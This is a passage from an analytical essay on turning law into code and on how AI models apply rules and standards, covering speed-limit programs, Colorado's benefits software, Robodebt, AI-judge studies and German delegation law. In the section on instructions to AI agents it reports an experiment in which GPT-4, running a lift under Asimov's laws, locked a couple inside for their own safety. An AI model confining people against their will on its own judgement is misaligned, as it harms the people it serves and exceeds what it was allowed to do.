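The programmers agreed on how fast the car was going but differed over what counts as an offence and how many offences a stretch of speeding amounts to. Suppose the sensor takes one reading a second and the car spends three minutes at 58 miles per hour where the limit is 55. A program that treats each reading as an offence issues 180 tickets, and one that treats the whole stretch as one offence issues one. A program that allows a tolerance of 5 miles per hour, as police officers often do, issues none. Nobody had needed to choose between these interpretations of the law before, because an officer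 with a speed gun usually takes one measurement and writes one ticket. The Prius also exceeded the limit on hills when its driver had set the cruise control to exactly the limit, so a program without any tolerance would fine a driver who was trying to comply.

The results also depended on the instructions. The researchers told some programmers to implement "the letter of the law" and gave others a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) traced the variation to whether people had coded the letter of the law or its intent. Programmers with the specification differed less from one another, but still differed. The programmers were students without legal training and worked on a single drive, so the spread is weak evidence of how far a real traffic authority's program would go wrong. It does show that many choices remain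 even after a legislature has set a number.

Whoever writes a specification makes those choices before anyone writes code, but that person then decides how strict the law is. In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argued that legislators wrote many laws expecting officials to be lenient. They divided enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and proposed that whoever automates one of these should preserve human discretion in the others. Red-light cameras already provide some leniency, often through a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. A fixed tolerance seems better than relying on an officer's mood, because every driver gets the same one and legislators can debate its size. But it can't excuse a driver who is rushing someone to hospital.

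Sometimes an organisation openly replaces a rule with one that is easier to measure. *Inside Baseball* (2026) examined baseball's automated system for calling balls and strikes, and found that it deliberately departs from a clear rule. The rulebook defines the strike zone by the batter's shoulders, trousers and knees as the batter prepares to swing. Major League Baseball's system instead uses fixed percentages of the batter's height, which may well be a better rule because crouching doesn't shrink the zone.

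Lawyers also disagree when they turn law into code. In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) had three legally trained research assistants independently encode four exceptions in Australia's Copyright Act, including those for parody and news reporting. They wrote IF–THEN statements in a formal logic in which one rule can override another. On average, their files were 4.27 per cent similar. The three then spent two hours agreeing on the key terms and encoded some other sections, and the similarity rose to 57.64 per cent.

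The sections in the second week dealt with what copyright is and what infringes it, and may have been easier to encode, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the meeting. The measure also compares code rather than legal results. Two files could use different names for the same idea and still give the same result in every case, or they could match perfectly and both be wrong. Witt and colleagues therefore wanted lawyers to check encoded rules against the courts' interpretation. They also concluded that no amount of preparation could remove some difficulties, such as uncertainty about the facts of a future case.

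### Colorado and Robodebt

Colorado introduced software for its benefits programmes in September 2004, after piloting it for only twenty days in a few counties. State programmers translated the policy into tables of conditions, and a private company, EDS, built the engine that applied them. Citron found that over the next two and a half years, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system, and it made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. Before the launch, about 2.9 per cent of food stamp decisions were wrong. A year later the figure was 7.4 per cent, compared with a national rate of 5.5 per cent.

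Few of the mistakes Citron listed involved vague law. The software denied Medicaid to women with breast or cervical cancer by applying income and asset limits that were not in federal or state law. It refused pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility". It stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems, although Colorado law forbade this in most cases, and gave food stamps to students who did not work the required twenty hours a week.

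A benefits lawyer would probably have spotted most of these mistakes, but the programmers did not know the policy. Citron also thought that programmers are drawn to simple yes-or-no questions and may leave out awkward exceptions. At the time, unemployed adults without children could get food stamps for only three months, subject to six exceptions, which referred to further exceptions. A programmer who coded only the three-month limit would have written a clear rule that misstated the law.

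Caseworkers reviewed the software's decisions before issuing them, but this did not prevent the errors. When they noticed an error, they often had to enter false data to get the right answer, and officials published 5,943 pages of instructions for working around the system. The mistake about cancer patients took two years to fix even though newspapers had reported it. An office can avoid much of this by having specialists write test cases for every exception, with the correct answers, before the programmers start. Nobody would need to read code to use the tests, and the office could run them again after each change in the law.

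Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid benefits, failed at an earlier step. Entitlement depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave income for a whole year. When those records didn't match the earnings a person had reported, and the person did not explain the discrepancy, the scheme often divided the annual figure evenly across the 26 fortnights and treated the result as what the person had earned.

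This goes wrong when, for example, someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and correctly claims benefits for the other thirteen fortnights with no income. The year's earnings are A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. Under a simplified version of the real test, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$150. Applying it to the average income gives an overpayment of A$425 (half of A$850) in each of the thirteen fortnights on benefits, or A$5,525 altogether, when the true overpayment is zero.

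The rule was precise and the arithmetic was correct, but the income figure was made up. Averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount all year, but much less accurate for people who move in and out of work, and they are the most likely to claim unemployment benefits. To disprove a debt, they often had to find payslips from years before.

Witt and colleagues reported that the government raised hundreds of thousands of wrong debts and reached a class action settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion. They described the legal errors as inadvertent, which seems too generous. The royal commission into the scheme reported in 2023 that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. Robodebt was therefore partly a failure to act on a problem officials knew about, which a better method of writing code wouldn't have fixed.

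### When models disagree about written rules

With a language model, nobody has to translate the norm into code, but someone or something still has to choose between possible readings, and different models choose differently. He, Nadeem and colleagues measured how often this happens in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They took 56 principles that the AI company Anthropic had published for its Claude models and reworded them as requirements, such as that a response must "support and encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Five openly available models then judged whether chatbot answers in 1,000 real conversations complied with each requirement.

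The models disagreed in more than half of the conversations for 20 of the 56 requirements. For two of these, including one about showing "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they disagreed in more than 85 per cent.

One dissenter among five judges is enough to break unanimity. If each model independently departed from the usual answer 13 per cent of the time, the panel would split in half of the conversations. A split in 85 per cent corresponds to a rate of about 32 per cent, which is high for a yes-or-no question. He and colleagues call all 56 requirements rules, but by Kaplow's test most are standards, even when worded with "must", because nobody has fixed in advance what counts as encouraging brotherhood, for example. The result therefore doesn't show that models would disagree about a rule such as a savings limit.

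He and colleagues then told the models how to interpret the text. They wrote twelve instructions based on principles that courts use to read statutes, such as reading the words narrowly, or broadly in the light of their purpose. They tested these on the five requirements that had caused the most disagreement, using 5,000 conversations. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no such instruction. How much an instruction helped depended on the requirement. Many of the twelve reduced disagreement over the requirement about making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the one about humanity's benefit.

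Rewording the requirements had a larger effect. For this test a single model played twelve interpreters, each following one of the instructions, and He and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy. If a share p of the interpreters answer yes, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

Entropy is 0 when all twelve interpreters agree, 0.41 when one dissents and 1 when they split evenly. It averaged 0.413 for a requirement to "minimize overall threats to humanity", about the same as if one interpreter had dissented in every conversation. After another model reworded the requirement to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", the average fell to 0.033. Entropy also fell steeply for the other four reworded requirements.

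Some of this agreement probably arose because the reworded rules demanded less. One original rule told the chatbot to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, and the reworded version told it not to "promote or condone" them. A strict reader would fail a pancake recipe under the original wording because it doesn't discourage torture, but everyone would pass it under the new one. Most of the seven people who compared the selected versions saw no substantial change in meaning. However, He and colleagues acknowledged that more consistent judgements may still miss what a rule's writer intended. An office that rewrites its guidance until its model gives stable answers should therefore have officials check a sample of those answers, in case the model is now consistently answering an easier question.

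### Turning a standard into rules

An office that wants software to apply a standard may be tempted to pick whichever reading is easiest to compute. Sheppard (2021), in *The Reasonableness Machine*, examined this temptation in American negligence law, where jurors decide whether a defendant behaved as a reasonably prudent person would. Lawyers disagree about what that means. Some readings are close to formulas. On one of them, reasonable conduct is average conduct. Another, named after the judge Learned Hand, finds a person careless for omitting a precaution if

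B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of an accident without it and L the loss the accident would cause. Other readings appeal to a community's conventions or to morality.

Sheppard expected supporters of automation to favour formulaic readings of "reasonable", such as "average", because they would be cheaper to program, even though few lawyers accept them. That would change results, because a program that equates reasonable with average would excuse drivers for looking at their phones on any road where most drivers do. Sheppard also predicted that better technology would make the mainstream readings affordable again, and language models have probably removed much of the formulas' cost advantage. But he argued that replacing jurors with any machine would take away one of the few ways ordinary citizens help decide what the law requires.

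Micro-directives, the machine-made instructions that Casey and Niblett predicted, are a more ambitious way of turning standards into rules. The legislature sets a goal, such as the best balance between safety and travel time, and the machine predicts which instruction would best serve that goal in a particular situation. *Robustness and Overcoming Brittleness of AI-Enabled Legal Micro-Directives* (2020) repeats an example in which a driver with twelve years' experience receives a speed limit of 51.2 miles per hour on a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 p.m. This limit is as definite as any on a road sign, but it takes account of the weather and the driver's experience, as a standard would.

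The machine can't calculate such a limit until someone has decided how much safety is worth in travel time. As an illustration, suppose that an hour of the driver's time is worth T pounds and that the expected cost of accidents per mile is k times the square of the speed v. The total cost per mile is then

C(v) = T/v + kv²,

and it is lowest at v = (T/2k)^(1/3). If that gives 51.2 miles per hour, doubling the value of the driver's time raises the limit to 64.5. The machine can estimate k from accident records, but it can't discover from them what an hour is worth compared with a broken leg. If the legislature says only that it wants a good balance, whoever programs the machine will make that choice.

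In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Rules, Standards, and Judicial Discretion*, Fagan and Levmore (2019) objected to the prediction itself. Machine learning finds patterns in past cases, so it loses its advantage when the future is unlike the past, particularly when new factors appear that aren't in the data. In those conditions, they argued, a looser standard can be better than a finely tuned rule, and people working with AI can do better than AI alone. For example, a machine might set a speed limit of 51.2 miles per hour using data from before there were electric scooters on the road. That limit could be too high once scooters appear, but a driver who only has to drive reasonably can slow down on seeing one.

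A missing factor can even reverse a pattern, and Fagan and Levmore considered this a serious danger in law. Suppose a court releases 440 defendants before trial and orders half of them to wear electronic tags, choosing mainly those it considers high-risk.

| | Tagged defendants who abscond | Untagged defendants who abscond |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1 of 20 (5%) | 16 of 200 (8%) |
| High risk | 60 of 200 (30%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
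| All | 61 of 220 (28%) | 24 of 220 (11%) |

Tagged defendants abscond less often within each group but much more often overall, because most of them were already high-risk. If the records don't include the judges' impression of risk, a system trained on the totals will wrongly estimate that tagging makes defendants more likely to abscond. More data of the same kind would only increase the statistical confidence in that estimate.

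Casey and Niblett's machine could keep learning as conditions change, which answers part of the objection. But it would still be out of date while it collected new results. If everyone drove at exactly the speed they were given, it would also get no evidence about whether another speed would have been better, so it would have to vary some people's limits as an experiment. Micro-directives therefore suit frequent decisions with measurable results in fairly stable conditions. Setting speed limits fits that description on most days, but the couple question doesn't, because no later event settles it.

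### Instructions to AI agents

People who give written instructions to AI agents, which carry out tasks such as sending messages or making payments, face the same choice between rules and standards. A shop could tell an agent to refund any order under £50 if the customer reports damage within 30 days, or to give refunds when that is fair. Under the rule, the agent would refuse a customer who reported late because they spent the thirtieth day in hospital, and dishonest customers could learn exactly what to claim. The standard could let the agent deal with both problems, but the shop wouldn't know what the agent treated as fair until it had started paying refunds.

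That meaning could also change when the shop replaces the model. All five models that He and colleagues tested tended to read requirements broadly, but some did so more than others, and most of them read a few requirements narrowly. So a shop that switched to a newer model could end up with a more generous refund policy without changing its instructions.

An agent can also do considerable harm while following a broad instruction. He and colleagues told GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, that it was operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm through inaction. A passenger had mentioned a lockdown because of a deadly virus, and a couple who seemed unaware of it wanted to go to the lobby. The model locked them in the lift for their own safety. It let them out later, after deciding that holding them longer would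 probably do more harm than good. Asimov's law forbids harm without ranking one kind above another, so the model itself had to weigh the harm of confinement against the risk of infection. A rule never to keep anyone in the lift against their will would have stopped the model from locking the couple in, if somebody had thought of it beforehand.

Courts keep standards under control by having judges follow earlier decisions and higher courts correct lower ones. He and colleagues argued that vague principles are riskier for AI because developers train models on them largely without comparable safeguards. The shop could build simple safeguards of its own by telling the agent what refunds are for, giving it a file of past decisions to follow, and having a manager review a sample of its decisions each week and add corrections to the file. The shop should also test any instruction about interpretation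 on its own cases, since the same instruction helped with some of He and colleagues' requirements but not others.

The shop can also combine the two forms by letting the agent decide what is fair up to £200 and making it ask a manager above that. The £200 limit is a rule about who decides, and the agent can apply it by comparing two numbers. It limits the loss from a single bad judgement, but it doesn't identify the difficult cases, because a £30 refund can raise a harder question of fairness than a £300 one.

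## How well AI applies rules and standards

To find out how often a model decides wrongly, an office needs test cases with known right answers. It can work out the answer to a savings calculation, but a case decided under a standard often has no answer that everyone accepts. Researchers who compare AI with judges have therefore used substitutes, such as a textbook reading of the law, the sentence a court passed or the opinions of a few hundred members of the public. The meaning of a 95 per cent score depends on which substitute they used.

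### One car accident, a rule and a standard

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters*, tested whether rules constrain judges more than standards do. They gave 61 American federal judges a realistic file on a fictitious car accident and 50 minutes to decide the case. The accident happened in Kansas or Nebraska and both parties lived in the other state, so each judge had to choose which state's law applied. Some judges acted as a Wyoming court, where a rule selects the law of the place where the accident happened. Others acted as a South Dakota court, where a standard selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which here pointed to the parties' home state. Klerman and Spamann also varied which party was more sympathetic, which made eight versions of the file in all, with fewer than eight judges per version on average.

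Surprisingly, there was at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges at all. Evidence that the rule constrained them more than the standard was also weak at best, and there was no evidence that sympathy influenced them. In the summary that Lutzi (2023) posted, the two researchers added that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to apply the rule instead. Klerman and Spamann (2021) also reported in their working version that many judges awarded full compensation where the law seemed to require a cap on damages.

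In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago gave the same task to GPT-5, an OpenAI model. GPT-5 followed the law in 100 per cent of cases, under both the rule and the standard, compared with 52 per cent for the judges. The judges followed the law more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant, according to a passage that a reader copied into a Hacker News discussion.

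The judges had only two states to choose from, so a coin toss would have scored 50 per cent. The margin of error for 61 judges is about 12 or 13 percentage points, so their overall score can't be distinguished from chance. They weren't choosing at random, though, since those who had the standard leaned towards the rule's answer. If fewer than half of that group chose the lawful state, and the two groups were about the same size, then more than 54 per cent of the judges who had the rule must have chosen the lawful state.

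A judge who picks the wrong state under the Wyoming rule has made a mistake, but a judge who does so under the South Dakota standard may be using the discretion that the standard gives. Posner and Saran acknowledged this, though they counted every departure from the law as an error. GPT-5's perfect score therefore measures accuracy under the rule, while under the standard it shows that GPT-5 always chose the reading that the researchers took to be the natural one.

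Both scores also come from a single legal question. If a model decides n varied cases without a mistake, its true error rate could still (at 95 per cent confidence) be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

That is about 31 per cent for eight cases and 1 per cent for 300. Running the same eight files a thousand times would show whether the model is consistent, but an office would learn little about how it would handle a new file.

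The judges may also have been the wrong comparison. One commenter on Hacker News pointed out that federal judges usually leave technical questions like this one to their clerks. A benefit office should compare a model with the staff who apply the office's rules every day, and they may well score higher than 52 per cent.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro also always followed the law, though some other models departed from it as the judges had. Posner and Saran concluded that models are moving towards complete formalism, which means deciding from the legal materials alone. They left open whether this makes models better or worse judges than people.

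### Precedent, sympathy and justice

An older model had already shown the same formalism in a case where judges had not. *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) asked judges to decide an appeal in a simulated war-crimes case. The study varied whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic. The precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than sympathy. The rates at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45 per cent between the two defendants.

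Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o and got the opposite result. Like the law students, the model was strongly affected by precedent but not by sympathy. They tried various prompts to make it decide more like the judges, but none worked.

Researchers can run this kind of experiment without knowing the right answer, because they only have to see which facts change the decision. To judge the results, they need a view about which facts should change it. Most lawyers would say that precedent should count and a defendant's charm should not, and by that test GPT-4o did better than the judges.

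Posner has suggested that models pick up the formalism from judicial opinions. In the original experiment, the judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and never mentioned the defendant's personal characteristics. A model that learned law from such opinions would learn the reasons judges give, which may not be their actual reasons. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports an April 2026 lecture in which Posner called this the "paradox of the official story". He thought the formalism might be a weakness, and asked whether anyone would want law students as judges. For a savings limit, though, it is mostly an advantage, since a claimant's likeability shouldn't affect the sum.

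Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, studied the conflict between rules and justice on a much larger scale. Their six experiments used short descriptions of cases and compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, across about 50,000 decisions.

Katz and Zamir found that people balanced the law against the justice of the particular case, while the models did not. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, both in their decisions and in their reasoning. When told to decide by justice, they disregarded the legal rules. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents made little difference. The models became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy, or to predict a judge's decision instead of making their own, but they were still far more rigid than people.

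Suppose a claimant has £16,300, which is over the limit, and most of it is tied up in a Lifetime ISA. If the office tells a model to apply the law, it will refuse the claim. If the office tells it to be fair, it may pay both this claimant and one with £25,000 in an ordinary account and a sympathetic story. An official might occasionally bend the limit for the first claimant but never for the second, and neither instruction produces that result. Whoever writes the instruction therefore settles in one line a question that officials would have weighed separately in thousands of claims.

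*AI and the Law*, a Bar-Ilan University page about Katz's research, describes a similar difference between people and GPT-4o in experiments on contracts. When the other side faced real hardship, people sometimes waived their rights or shared a loss. GPT-4o almost never shared a loss, and it treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally correct.

These studies used human decisions as the benchmark, so they show that the models differ from people but not that the models are worse. Balancing can also be inconsistent, because two officials may strike different balances in identical cases. The three models in the large study date from 2024 and 2025, but the results for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro suggest that newer models are no less formalist.

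### Rigid and ungrounded mistakes

Where a court has already decided a case, researchers can treat its decision as the right answer. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 256 concluded criminal cases from 18 countries, with recordings, images and documents. Law professors and practising lawyers wrote three judgments for each case. The first gives the court's actual decision. The second is rigid and applies the statute to the facts regardless of the circumstances. The third is ungrounded: it argues from the story of the case and relies on legal bases that the record doesn't support.

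The model receives the evidence, the statutes that might apply and some comparable precedents. It has to produce the charge, the disposition (the kind of outcome, such as prison or a fine), the length of any sentence and its reasons. Tu and colleagues then measure how far its outcome is from that of each of the three judgments. For dispositions d and d′ and sentences s and s′, the distance is

ρ = λ₁ × [1 if d ≠ d′, otherwise 0] + λ₂ × |log(1 + s) − log(1 + s′)| / log(1 + s_max),

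where s_max is the longest sentence in the data and the two λs are weights. Because of the logarithms, the difference between one year and two counts about as much as the difference between ten and twenty.

The benchmark classifies the model's answer by whichever of the three judgments is nearest, which is a fairly forgiving test. Suppose the court gave 12 months in prison, the rigid judgment gives 36 and the model gives 20. Before weighting, the model's sentence is at a distance of 0.48 from the court's and 0.57 from the rigid judgment's, so the benchmark counts the model as agreeing with the court even though its sentence is two-thirds longer.

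If R answers are nearest to the rigid judgment and U to the ungrounded one, the polarity of a model's mistakes is

(R − U) / (R + U).

It runs from −1, when every mistake is ungrounded, to +1, when every mistake is rigid. Tu and colleagues tested seven models on 128 of the cases. The first three in the table are open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the rest are commercial.

| Model | Nearest to the court | Rigid | Ungrounded | Polarity |
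|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 26 | 58 | −0.38 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 19 | 39 | −0.34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85 | 15 | 28 | −0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 | +0.50 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 | +0.54 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 | +0.17 |
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 | +0.75 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did best, coming nearest to the court in 93.75 per cent of cases. It named exactly the right charge in 89 per cent and gave exactly the same sentence as the court in 85 per cent. Seven of its eight mistakes were rigid.

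Tu and colleagues conclude that as models scale up, their mistakes shift from relying on unsupported grounds to rigidly following the statute's default outcome. The counts suggest, more modestly, that both kinds of mistake become less common but rigid ones decline less. GPT-5.6 made 7 rigid mistakes to Qwen's 19, and 1 ungrounded mistake to Qwen's 39. The numbers are also small, and the margin of error for Gemini is so wide that its mistakes could lean either way.

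One comparison suggests why this happens. When Qwen used a method that searches the supplied legal materials, its ungrounded mistakes fell from 39 to 2, but its rigid ones rose from 19 to 23. Reading the law more carefully keeps a model from inventing grounds, but doesn't help it predict when a court would depart from the usual outcome. That depends on local practice and on how much weight judges give to particular circumstances, little of which is in the statute. A stronger model probably reads the law better without such help but still has the same gap.

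Tu and colleagues tried to fill the gap in their system, JusticeAgent, by adding notes on how courts had responded to similar circumstances. They report that without these notes, mistakes shift towards the statutory default, but their figures hardly support this. Removing the notes raised rigid mistakes from 12 to 14 and ungrounded ones from 7 to 9. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown how to make a model less rigid without making it less reliable.

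A court's decision is also an imperfect measure of the right answer. If judges are lenient towards defendants they like, as in the war-crimes experiment, the law may support some of the "rigid" mistakes better than it supports the court's decisions. The cases came from public recordings, so some may have been in a model's training data. Tu and colleagues changed the names and withheld the outcomes, but a distinctive case could still be recognisable.

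### Ordinary people as the right answer

Some legal questions depend partly on what ordinary people think, so a survey can provide a benchmark. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, used surveys to study rules whose wording conflicts with their purpose, as in Fuller's example of the army truck. In their first experiment, 115 people and four models judged cases under four rules, including "no vehicles in the park" and a restaurant's ban on dogs, which was meant to keep out unruly pets. Derek, who is blind, brings a well-trained guide dog into the restaurant, which violates only the wording. Bill brings a naughty monkey, which violates only the purpose. Other customers violate both or neither.

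Wording and purpose both influenced the models' judgements, as they did people's. To rule out memorisation, the researchers wrote new versions of the cases and tested only models that had finished training before those versions existed. People and all four models gave slightly less weight to the wording in the new versions, which nobody had predicted. In further experiments, which brought the total to 13 models, wording and purpose still influenced judgements after changes to the instructions and the rating scale.

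A model can read a rule in light of its purpose and still ignore sympathy, so this result need not contradict the finding that models are formalists. A guide dog falls outside the purpose of the restaurant's ban, but a defendant's good character has no bearing on whether an act was a war crime. Nunes and colleagues also asked a different question, which was whether someone "broke the rule" rather than what a judge should do about it.

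A model's answer isn't legally right just because most people agree with it. On Schauer's account, Derek has broken the rule. An office that wants a limit applied strictly may not want a model that judges rules as most people do.

For standards, surveys seem a more natural benchmark. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) repeated three published studies of how laypeople judge negligence, consent and contracts, using nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. He treated each new session with a model as a separate participant and randomly assigned it one version of a case. Sessions shared no memory, so the model couldn't adjust its answers to look consistent.

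The models reproduced some patterns that differ from what law textbooks teach. In judging negligence, they gave more weight to what people normally do than to costs and benefits, which Learned Hand's formula makes decisive. They also judged hidden fees in a contract to be more enforceable than fair, as ordinary consumers do. But Arbel found that models were better at identifying what matters to people than how much it matters. They exaggerated some effects and understated others, which is a serious limitation when an official has to set an amount, such as the length of a notice period or the size of a refund.

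Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models and 500 people 25 questions that each called for an amount. The models came from six companies, were all released in 2024 or 2025, and answered each question 20 times. About half the people gave the amount they considered legally reasonable, and the others gave the amount they considered ideal. The models' answers generally fell within the range of the human answers, but some of the medians were far apart.

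| What is reasonable? | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Detaining an immigrant in order to deport them | 10 days | 90 days |
| Waiting for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| A police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Barring a former employee from working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |

On detention, a randomly chosen model answer gave a longer period than a randomly chosen person's about 94 per cent of the time. Patel and colleagues wrote that no median was wildly different from the human one, which is hard to accept when one is nine times the other. They noted that these differences favour governments and companies, though they had not designed the questions to test for that. American immigration law sets a basic period of 90 days for removing someone after a final order, so the models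 may have been reproducing that legal limit. If so, their answers were closer to the law than the public's, but were not judgements of what was reasonable.

The models also agreed with one another more than people did. Nearly all of them answered 24 hours when asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a tenant's home for repairs. Patel and colleagues concluded that the models had treated a standard as a rule. The study's design probably encouraged this. Applying a standard depends on the circumstances, but the question gave no facts about the repair or the tenant, and the models were instructed to answer without reasoning. A more revealing test would be to add a burst pipe, or a tenant who works nights, and check whether the answer changes.

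How well a model matches human judgment also depends on who is surveyed. Across all 25 questions, the models' answers were slightly closer to those of men, white people, people over 45 and people with degrees. The differences were at most a quarter of a standard deviation, but an office that tested a model against a panel of such people would overestimate how closely it matches people in general.

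Some evidence suggests that models do not track human judgement. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges* describes research by Chen, who sent more than 800,000 queries to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and found that they do not interpret texts as people do. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, argue that using a model to find the ordinary meaning of a legal text only draws attention to the discretionary choices involved. For example, somebody has to choose the model and word the question. A model's success with guide dogs and hidden fees is therefore a reason to test it on the couple question, but not to rely on it there without a test.

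### When nobody knows the right answer

Better evidence would not settle some cases. Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026) describes a paper that calls one class of these cases imprecise, meaning that the facts are settled but do not determine which side of the legal line the case falls on. For example, if Louise and Andy share a home and holidays but keep separate bank accounts, officials could know everything about their life together and still disagree about whether they are living as a married couple.

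Researchers often use the average of many human decisions as a substitute for the right answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared sentences given by versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with those given by 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. They were also closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were, which the study took as a sign that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than people.

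A decision-maker can be close to the average decision merely by being consistent. Suppose four judges give sentences of 4, 6, 10 and 12 years. Their average is 8, and they differ from it by 3 years on average. A model that always gives 10 years differs from it by only 2, so it looks more accurate than the judges. If 8 years is the right sentence, the model still adds two years to every defendant's sentence. If 6 is right, the model is off by 4 years, compared with an average of 3 for the judges.

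Statisticians separate the two kinds of error with the formula

average squared error = bias² + variance,

where bias is the distance between the decider's average and the right answer, and variance measures how much the decisions scatter. With 6 years as the right answer, the judges have a bias of 2 and a variance of 10, for a total of 14. The model has no variance at all, but its bias of 4 gives a total of 16. Consistency removes the second term and leaves the first as it was. The first is also the term that an office can't calculate without knowing the right answer.

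The models that Nunes and colleagues tested varied less in their answers than people did, even after the researchers adjusted each model's temperature, a setting that controls how much its answers vary, to match the human spread as closely as possible. In the first experiment, the typical spread was between 0.57 and 0.70 points on the rating scale for the models and 1.16 for people. An even split among experienced officials is a sign that a case is difficult, and an office that gets twenty identical answers from a model has no such sign. Posner would still want a person to decide a case that could go either way, though that has more to do with legitimacy than with accuracy.

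An office can detect some of a model's errors even when nobody can say what the right decision is. According to Bar-Ilan University, Katz proposes to assess AI decisions of this kind on five dimensions: accuracy, consistency, bias, sensitivity and persuasiveness. The office can test sensitivity and bias with pairs of files that differ in a single fact. If Louise and Andy start to pool their money, a model should be no less likely to find that they live as a couple. If only their surnames change, its answer should stay the same. A model that fails either test has gone wrong on at least one file in the pair.

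### One mistake, repeated

Consistency also changes how mistakes are distributed. Suppose an office decides 1,000 cases a year involving a particular kind of relationship, such as that between a claimant and a live-in carer. A hundred officials decide ten cases each, and each official independently has a 10 per cent chance of having misunderstood how the guidance applies. The office will make 100 wrong decisions a year on average, and usually between 40 and 160.

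Suppose instead that one model decides all of these cases, also with a 10 per cent chance of having misunderstood the guidance. The expected number of wrong decisions is still 100, but the model will make either none (a 90 per cent chance) or 1,000 (a 10 per cent chance). If it has misunderstood, every carer's case will go wrong in the same way, so the decisions will still look consistent.

Such a mistake is hard to notice from inside the office. When officials disagree, a claimant refused by one may succeed with another, and the difference shows that there is something to discuss. The same model, run again, will probably repeat its first answer. Using several models helps only if their mistakes are independent. If three reviewers are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, a majority of them is wrong in 2.8 per cent of cases when their mistakes are independent, but in 10 per cent when they share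 the same misunderstanding. Models from different companies may be closer to the second situation, because developers train them on overlapping data by similar methods. The near-unanimous answer of 24 hours, for example, came from models from six companies.

Once somebody has found a mistake that an AI repeats across cases, the office can correct it for every future case by changing one instruction. With a hundred human officials, it would have to retrain all of them if it didn't know which ten had misunderstood. The office can also find the past cases with the same features and decide them again. But to find the mistake, it needs people who can decide some of those cases independently and well.

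## What the law lets officials and courts delegate

An office may have no legal right to use a model even if the model decides as accurately as its staff. That right can depend on whether the official has discretion, how much the decision affects someone, what the office uses the system for, or whether the parties have agreed to it, and the criteria vary by country. Laws rarely refer directly to whether a rule or a standard governs the decision.

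### Germany, Bavaria and Austria

Germany comes closest to Citron's idea of sorting decisions by the kind of norm they apply. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act (Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*) lets an authority issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Administrative acts are binding official decisions, such as building permits and, in the view of some German lawyers, red traffic lights. An authority has discretion when it can choose the outcome. It has a margin of assessment when it judges whether someone meets a condition, such as suitability for promotion, and the courts largely accept its judgement.

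This leaves out most standards. German courts normally decide for themselves whether an official has applied a vague phrase correctly, so the phrase alone gives the official no margin of assessment. *Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026) gives the example of a "prevailing public interest". Deciding whether one exists takes complex judgement, but the law then dictates the outcome. Some scholars read section 35a as excluding such decisions too, though its legislative history doesn't support that reading. When full automation entered German federal law in 2017, no software could apply such a phrase, so the gap hardly mattered. Now a language model can, and the wording of section 35a wouldn't stop a legislature from letting it do so.

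Legislatures have so far given few permissions. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer name vehicle registration and broadcasting fee notices. Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* repeats the ban on discretion and margins of assessment for the fee notices. They also mention motorway speed limits that algorithms set in real time. These limits resemble Casey and Niblett's micro-directives, except that all drivers on a stretch of road get the same one.

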